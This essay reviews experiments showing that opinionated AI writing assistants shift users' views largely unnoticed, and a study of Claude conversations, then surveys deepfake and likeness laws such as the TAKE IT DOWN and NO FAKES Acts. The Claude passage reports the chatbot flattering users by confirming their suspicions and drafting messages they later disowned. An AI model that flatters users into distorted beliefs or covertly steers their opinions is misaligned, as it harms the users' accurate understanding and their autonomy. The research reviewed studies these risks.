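An AI system can affect a person's views without information about who they are. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Participants could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them.

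People whose assistant was slanted towards one side were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for that side in their posts. This alone doesn't show that they changed their minds, because people paid to finish a task may accept whatever text appears. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the effect persisted among those who spent four to six minutes on their posts.

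A survey after the writing task provides better evidence. Of the participants whose assistant had favoured social media, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, which researchers usually call a small effect. The assistants' slant is the most likely cause, because participants were assigned to assistants at random and the two groups with slanted assistants moved in opposite directions.

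Few participants noticed that their assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. When the suggestions opposed their own view, 30% recognised this, compared with only 10% when the suggestions supported it. If consent is what separates acceptable influence from injury, this finding matters more than the size of the shift in opinion, because people can't consent to influence they haven't noticed.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) tested the idea again in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, publishing their plans before collecting data. Topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.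 Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice the bias. The shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that telling participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in their opinions. The suggestions also had more effect than ready-written arguments for the same position. Both results fit the idea that people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour. Someone who has just helped to write a case against the death penalty has a reason to think that she believes it, even if she has been told that the suggestions were biased.

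These experiments show that a slanted assistant can shift opinions, but not whether ordinary assistants do. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant. Their task took about six minutes on average, and participants gave their opinions in the same session, so it is unclear whether the shift would fade by the next day or grow over years of daily use.

An opinion about social media is also very different from a sense of self. People can change their minds about the death penalty and still be the same people, and the loss of initiative that Schiller and colleagues describe might not change their opinions. To detect that loss, researchers would have to follow assistant users for months and compare them with similar people who did not use an assistant.

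### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for loss of autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. The team calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. What someone values is rarely clear from a chat log, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models rated each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe.

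Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's belief that the government is plotting against them. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000.

Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common when people discussed their personal lives. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

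The team also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred, and found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". These users no longer recognised themselves in what they had sent, which is closer to an injury to the sense of self than anything in the writing experiments.

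Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret. But classification errors could also make them too high. In the team's check, over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of its severe ratings would be wrong.

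The conversations also differ from the experiments in how the influence works. Jakesch and colleagues built an assistant that pulled people towards its own position. In the Claude conversations, the most common way of distorting reality was flattery. Users asked Claude to confirm what they already suspected, Claude did so, and they built on the answer. A study that measured only movement towards a model's opinions would miss this. However, the logs have no control group, so some of these users might have become just as convinced without Claude.

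Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. The share was below average only when users had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't their own, and these users often expressed regret. Asking users whether they approve of an assistant's influence will therefore miss many of those it has misled.

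In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not establish why. Newer models may have contributed, users may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers studied each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone who asked Claude to script every message to a partner was still doing so months later.

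## Laws on likeness and voice, and what is known of their effects

Lawmakers have focused more on AI that copies people's faces and voices than on AI that exposes their identities or shifts their opinions. Some of the new laws punish people who make or share deepfakes, while others place duties on the platforms that host them or the companies that supply the tools to make them. A few give people a right over their own voice and likeness that they can enforce in court.

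### Crimes of making and sharing sexual deepfakes

Most countries that have legislated against sexual deepfakes began by banning people from sharing them. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) found that a smaller but growing number also punish people who make them or ask others to make them. A man who makes a fake nude of a coworker and keeps it on his phone commits no crime under a law that covers only sharing.

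The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence in England and Wales to deliberately make or request an intimate image of someone who has not consented, unless the defendant reasonably believed that the person had. The offence came into force in February 2026, and prosecutors don't have to prove a motive. The Republic of Ireland's offence instead covers sharing or threatening to share such images, and prosecutors must show that the defendant intended harm or was reckless about it. The English offence is easier to prove, but only magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious crimes, can try it.

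South Korea has some of the broadest offences and punishes even people who watch such material. The table gives maximum sentences from Bailie's briefing.

| Jurisdiction | Conduct | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Making | 7 years |
| South Korea | Possessing, buying, saving or watching | 3 years |
| Australia (federal) | Transmitting | 6 years, or 7 if the sender also made or altered it |
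| United States (federal) | Publishing or threatening to publish | 2 years |
| Florida | Making or requesting | 5 years |
| Texas | Making or sharing | 1 year |
| Netherlands | Making or possessing | 1 year |

By August 2026, every US state except Ohio and New Mexico had a law on sexually explicit deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). This count does not reflect differences in penalties, and the maximum sentence in Florida is five times as long as in Texas. European Union countries have until June 2027 to meet a common minimum standard, which covers sharing such deepfakes and threatening to share them, but not making them.

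The federal offence in the table comes from the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. To limit the risk to free speech, Congress confined the offence to fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic image and excluded matters of public concern, so a crude sexual cartoon of a senator is not a crime under the act.

In September 2026, a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison, the first sentence under the act. Cole reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026) that his crimes involved both real and AI-generated images, as well as threats of violence against many victims. His sentence therefore gives little idea of what someone convicted only of publishing a deepfake would receive.

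### The 48-hour removal rule

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires platforms to remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. Platforms had a year to prepare, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the rule on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) also opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore a request or offer no way to make one. It can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

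The FTC began with warning letters, writing to at least 15 large technology companies on 11 May, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide to the act. On 20 May it wrote to 12 more companies that offered nudification tools and, according to the FTC, appeared to give victims no way to request removal. It told these 12 companies that the letters were not formal findings that they had broken the law. In September the FTC was still telling the public how to report platforms that missed the deadline, in its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

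Criminal enforcement has gone further. Orrick notes that federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests under the act. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that the department seized the sites in June.

The removal rule has two important gaps. The 48 hours begin only when someone requests removal, so the rule doesn't help a victim who doesn't know about the image. It also covers only nudity and sexually explicit conduct. Many users had asked Grok to put women in bikinis, but the act doesn't require platforms to remove an ordinary bikini picture, even if the woman finds it humiliating.

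Critics of the act worry more that platforms will remove too much. A platform that leaves up an unlawful image risks a penalty, but the act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The act gives the person who posted an image no procedure for contesting its removal, and it sets no specific penalty for a false request. A platform with thousands of requests and two days to answer each has good reason to delete images before reviewing them. Supporters reply that victims can't wait for a lengthy review while strangers copy the image, and that anyone making a request must sign it and state in good faith that the image is non-consensual. This reply is stronger for nudes of private individuals, where a mistaken removal usually does the public little harm, than for news photographs that contain nudity.

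### Rights over one's own voice and face

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them for damages of $150,000 or more, so victims would not have to depend on prosecutors to act. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in January 2026, during the controversy over Grok, but it also needed House approval. It had not become law by 30 September, when Senator Ted Cruz described the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which he had sponsored, as the only major AI-related bill this Congress had enacted.

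Other laws go beyond sexual images. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people's voices from unauthorised imitation and allows record companies to enforce the rights of artists under contract to them. Denmark has proposed using copyright law to give people more control over deepfakes of their voice and image. Copyright normally protects works that people create, and a person's face is not such a work. According to Bailie, the Danish plan was still a proposal in August 2026, and people were debating whether copyright was the right framework and whether Denmark needed new rights at all.

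The most detailed plan is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, the fourth version of the idea in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). It would give every individual, famous or not, a federal property right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A digital replica is a new, highly realistic computer-made representation that people can readily identify as that individual. The details below come from the version the Senate Judiciary Committee approved.

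**Licensing.** A living person could not sell the right outright, and creditors could not take it in bankruptcy. A person could license it for up to ten years, in a signed agreement with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. Licences for children would need court approval, last no more than five years and end when the child turned 18. These limits on length and form would not apply if a union had negotiated terms for digital replicas. If an actor licensed her voice for audiobooks, the publisher could keep selling the finished recordings after the licence expired.

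**Liability.** Anyone who knowingly made an unauthorised replica available to the public could owe the person $5,000 per work or actual damages plus profits, whichever was greater. A platform that had made a good-faith effort could owe $25,000 per work. One that had made no such effort could owe $5,000 for every copy or display, up to $750,000 per work, a limit that 150 copies of one fake song would reach. Labelling a replica as AI-made or unauthorised would be no defence. That fits the complaint of the girl in Thorn's survey who said that victims can't deny an image with their face on it.

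The bill would require platforms to remove the material as soon as technically and practically feasible after a valid notice, with no 48-hour deadline. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to use a digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file, to find and remove matching copies uploaded later. This matching might miss videos that had been cropped or re-edited.

The bill exempts fleeting uses and, with conditions, news, documentaries, commentary, scholarship, satire and parody. None of these exceptions would apply to a replica showing sexually explicit conduct.

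Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's main sponsors, has defended it as a tool against scams. But it might do little against the familiar scam of calling a mother in her son's voice, because its main liability rule concerns replicas made available to the public, and a private call to one person may not count. The rule also would not cover someone who made a fake and kept it to himself.

### Satire, removal and anonymity

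The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on 18 June 2026, as Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight reported. But Cruz and three other senators raised concerns, mostly about free speech, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

On 30 September, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he asked whether the law might affect satire from The Onion or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that the bill would not threaten free speech. Senator Chris Coons, the bill's lead sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" after its hearings and committee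 votes.

On paper, the bill's exception for satire covers Cruz's example. But a platform would have to decide whether a video was satire before any court did, and it would lose more by wrongly leaving a video up than by wrongly removing one. If it thought there was a 5% chance that a court would reject the satire defence, leaving the video up would have an expected cost of at least $1,250, based on the minimum award of $25,000. Removing it would cost almost nothing. The bill reduces damages if a platform reasonably believed that something was not a digital replica, but not if it reasonably believed that a replica was satire.

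The person who posted the video could send a counter-notice. It would need a signature witnessed in person by a notary, an address and telephone number, and agreement to be sued in federal court. If the platform then chose to restore the video, it would have to wait at least 14 days, so a parody of a candidate that a platform removed in the last week of a campaign would not come back before the vote. The platform would also pass the counter-notice, with the poster's name and address, to whoever had complained.

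The bill could also expose anonymous authors through subpoenas. A person who says that someone has copied her could ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring the platform to identify the uploader. She would have to swear to use the information only to protect her rights under the bill, but no judge would first decide whether the video was unlawful. This would help victims find their abusers, but powerful people could also use it to identify critics.

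NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told Roll Call that the bill would reward platforms for removing lawful material and called its counter-notice system "unworkable". Supporters can point out that the counter-notice is itself a concession. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presents it as an addition to protect free speech. Anyone who knowingly sent a false notice, or sent one without considering the exceptions in good faith, would owe at least $25,000. That should deter companies that send notices in bulk. It would do less to deter a politician who sincerely but wrongly thought a sketch went beyond parody, and the sketch's author would still have to sue to collect.

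### Who profits from a right that people can license

The RIAA, which represents the recording industry, welcomed the committee's vote in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). The bill would let a record company with an exclusive contract sue over a replica of its artist, and it contains no requirement that the artist agree. SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and broadcasters, gathered more than 16,000 signatures in support, and YouTube and TikTok also back the bill.

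The right would be worth most to the families of famous people. It would last for ten years after a person's death. The heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years, if they showed that they had authorised recent public use of the voice or likeness. Having an old recording on sale would count. A singer's heirs could therefore renew the right easily, while a schoolteacher's family would normally lose it after ten years.

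Living people risk signing the right away without thinking. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the advocacy groups Public Knowledge and the Electronic Frontier Foundation have raised concerns about "click-wrap" licences, in which a user agrees to a company's terms by clicking a button. US law generally accepts a click as a signature, so the bill's requirement for a signed agreement may not prevent this. The bill also requires a reasonably specific description of the uses, which offers more protection, though how much depends on how courts interpret "reasonably". Supporters can answer that people have even less control without the right. Under the bill, someone whose face appeared in a fake advertisement could sue without proving a financial loss, and the defendant would have to pay her legal fees if she won.

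### Bans on nudification tools

A ban on tools can apply even when nobody shares the images. Such a case helped prompt Minnesota's law. In 2024 Molly Kelley learned that a man she knew had used nudification tools on photographs of her and about 80 other women. State senator Erin Maye Quade, who sponsored the ban, told the Associated Press in 2025 that the images' existence was harmful, not only their distribution.

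In July 2026 xAI, the company behind Grok, asked a federal court in Minnesota to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, sided with the company on the law and called it "ridiculously overbroad", although he thinks people should shun both nudification apps and Grok's undressing of people. US courts can strike down a law that restricts a substantial amount of protected speech along with the conduct it legitimately targets. The makers of a general image editor can't easily tell whether a user is altering a picture of himself, working with a consenting model or undressing a classmate. If they are liable for every misuse, they may block lawful uses too.

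The NO FAKES Act would use a narrower definition, making a company liable for a tool only if it had designed the tool primarily to copy specific people without permission, promoted it for that purpose, or offered a tool with little other commercial use. This would protect companies that make ordinary image editors. It would probably also protect the company behind a general chatbot like Grok from liability for the tool itself, even though Grok's account on X produced sexualised images on a far larger scale than most apps built for that purpose could.

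The European Union has also chosen to ban AI tools for sexual deepfakes. In May 2026 its negotiators agreed to add the ban to the AI Act as part of a package of amendments called the Omnibus (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). The ban applies from 2 December 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured its effects. The AI Act also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial, but this duty doesn't cover people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it usually wouldn't apply to a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate.

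### Evidence that the laws work

The clearest test of how a legal duty affects removals predates the federal rule. In 2024 Li Qiwei and colleagues posted on X 50 AI-generated nude images of people who did not exist. They reported 25 as copyright infringement and 25 under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

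Chance can't explain a difference of 25 to 0, even though the samples were small. If X had been removing even one in nine of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, all 25 reports would have failed only about 5% of the time. The most likely explanation is that US copyright law exposes a platform to liability if it ignores a valid notice, while in 2024 no comparable federal duty applied to non-consensual nudity. The audit supports the idea that a legal duty can get images removed quickly. Victims could rarely use copyright notices themselves, because the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it.

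These results are a baseline for the TAKE IT DOWN Act and don't show how X behaves under it. No comparable audit from after 19 May 2026 appears to exist. Repeating the audit would show whether X responds to reports of non-consensual nudity within 48 hours, but it would measure only images that somebody had found and reported.

For the same reason, a platform's removal total says little about how much harm it has prevented. The total depends on four quantities: the number of images posted (*N*), the share that victims learn about (*k*), the share of those that they report (*r*), and the share of those that the platform removes (*t*):

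removals = *N* × *k* × *r* × *t*

Suppose that people post 10,000 fake nudes, victims discover 20% of them and report half of those, and the platform removes 90% of the reported images. It removes 900 and leaves 9,100 online. If people post twice as many the next year and the percentages stay the same, the platform can announce that removals have doubled to 1,800, but 18,200 of that year's images will remain online.

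The number of criminal cases is an equally ambiguous measure of whether a law works. South Korean police recorded 180 deepfake sex crimes in 2023 and about 1,200 in 2024. During 2024, press reports about deepfake groups on the messaging app Telegram caused a national outcry, and legislators widened the law. Offenders may have made more deepfakes that year, victims may have become more willing to report them, or the police may have tried harder. A successful law could produce more cases at first, as victims came forward, and fewer later, as offenders were deterred, but few cases could also mean that the law was failing and victims had given up on the police.

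The number of laws passed is even weaker evidence, since a legislature can pass a law that nobody enforces. Even a real fall in the number of images may have another cause. X restricted Grok's image editing on 14 January 2026, four months before the FTC began enforcing the removal rule and more than ten months before the EU's ban applied. A study comparing the last days of 2025 with the end of 2026 could easily attribute the effect of X's change to those laws.
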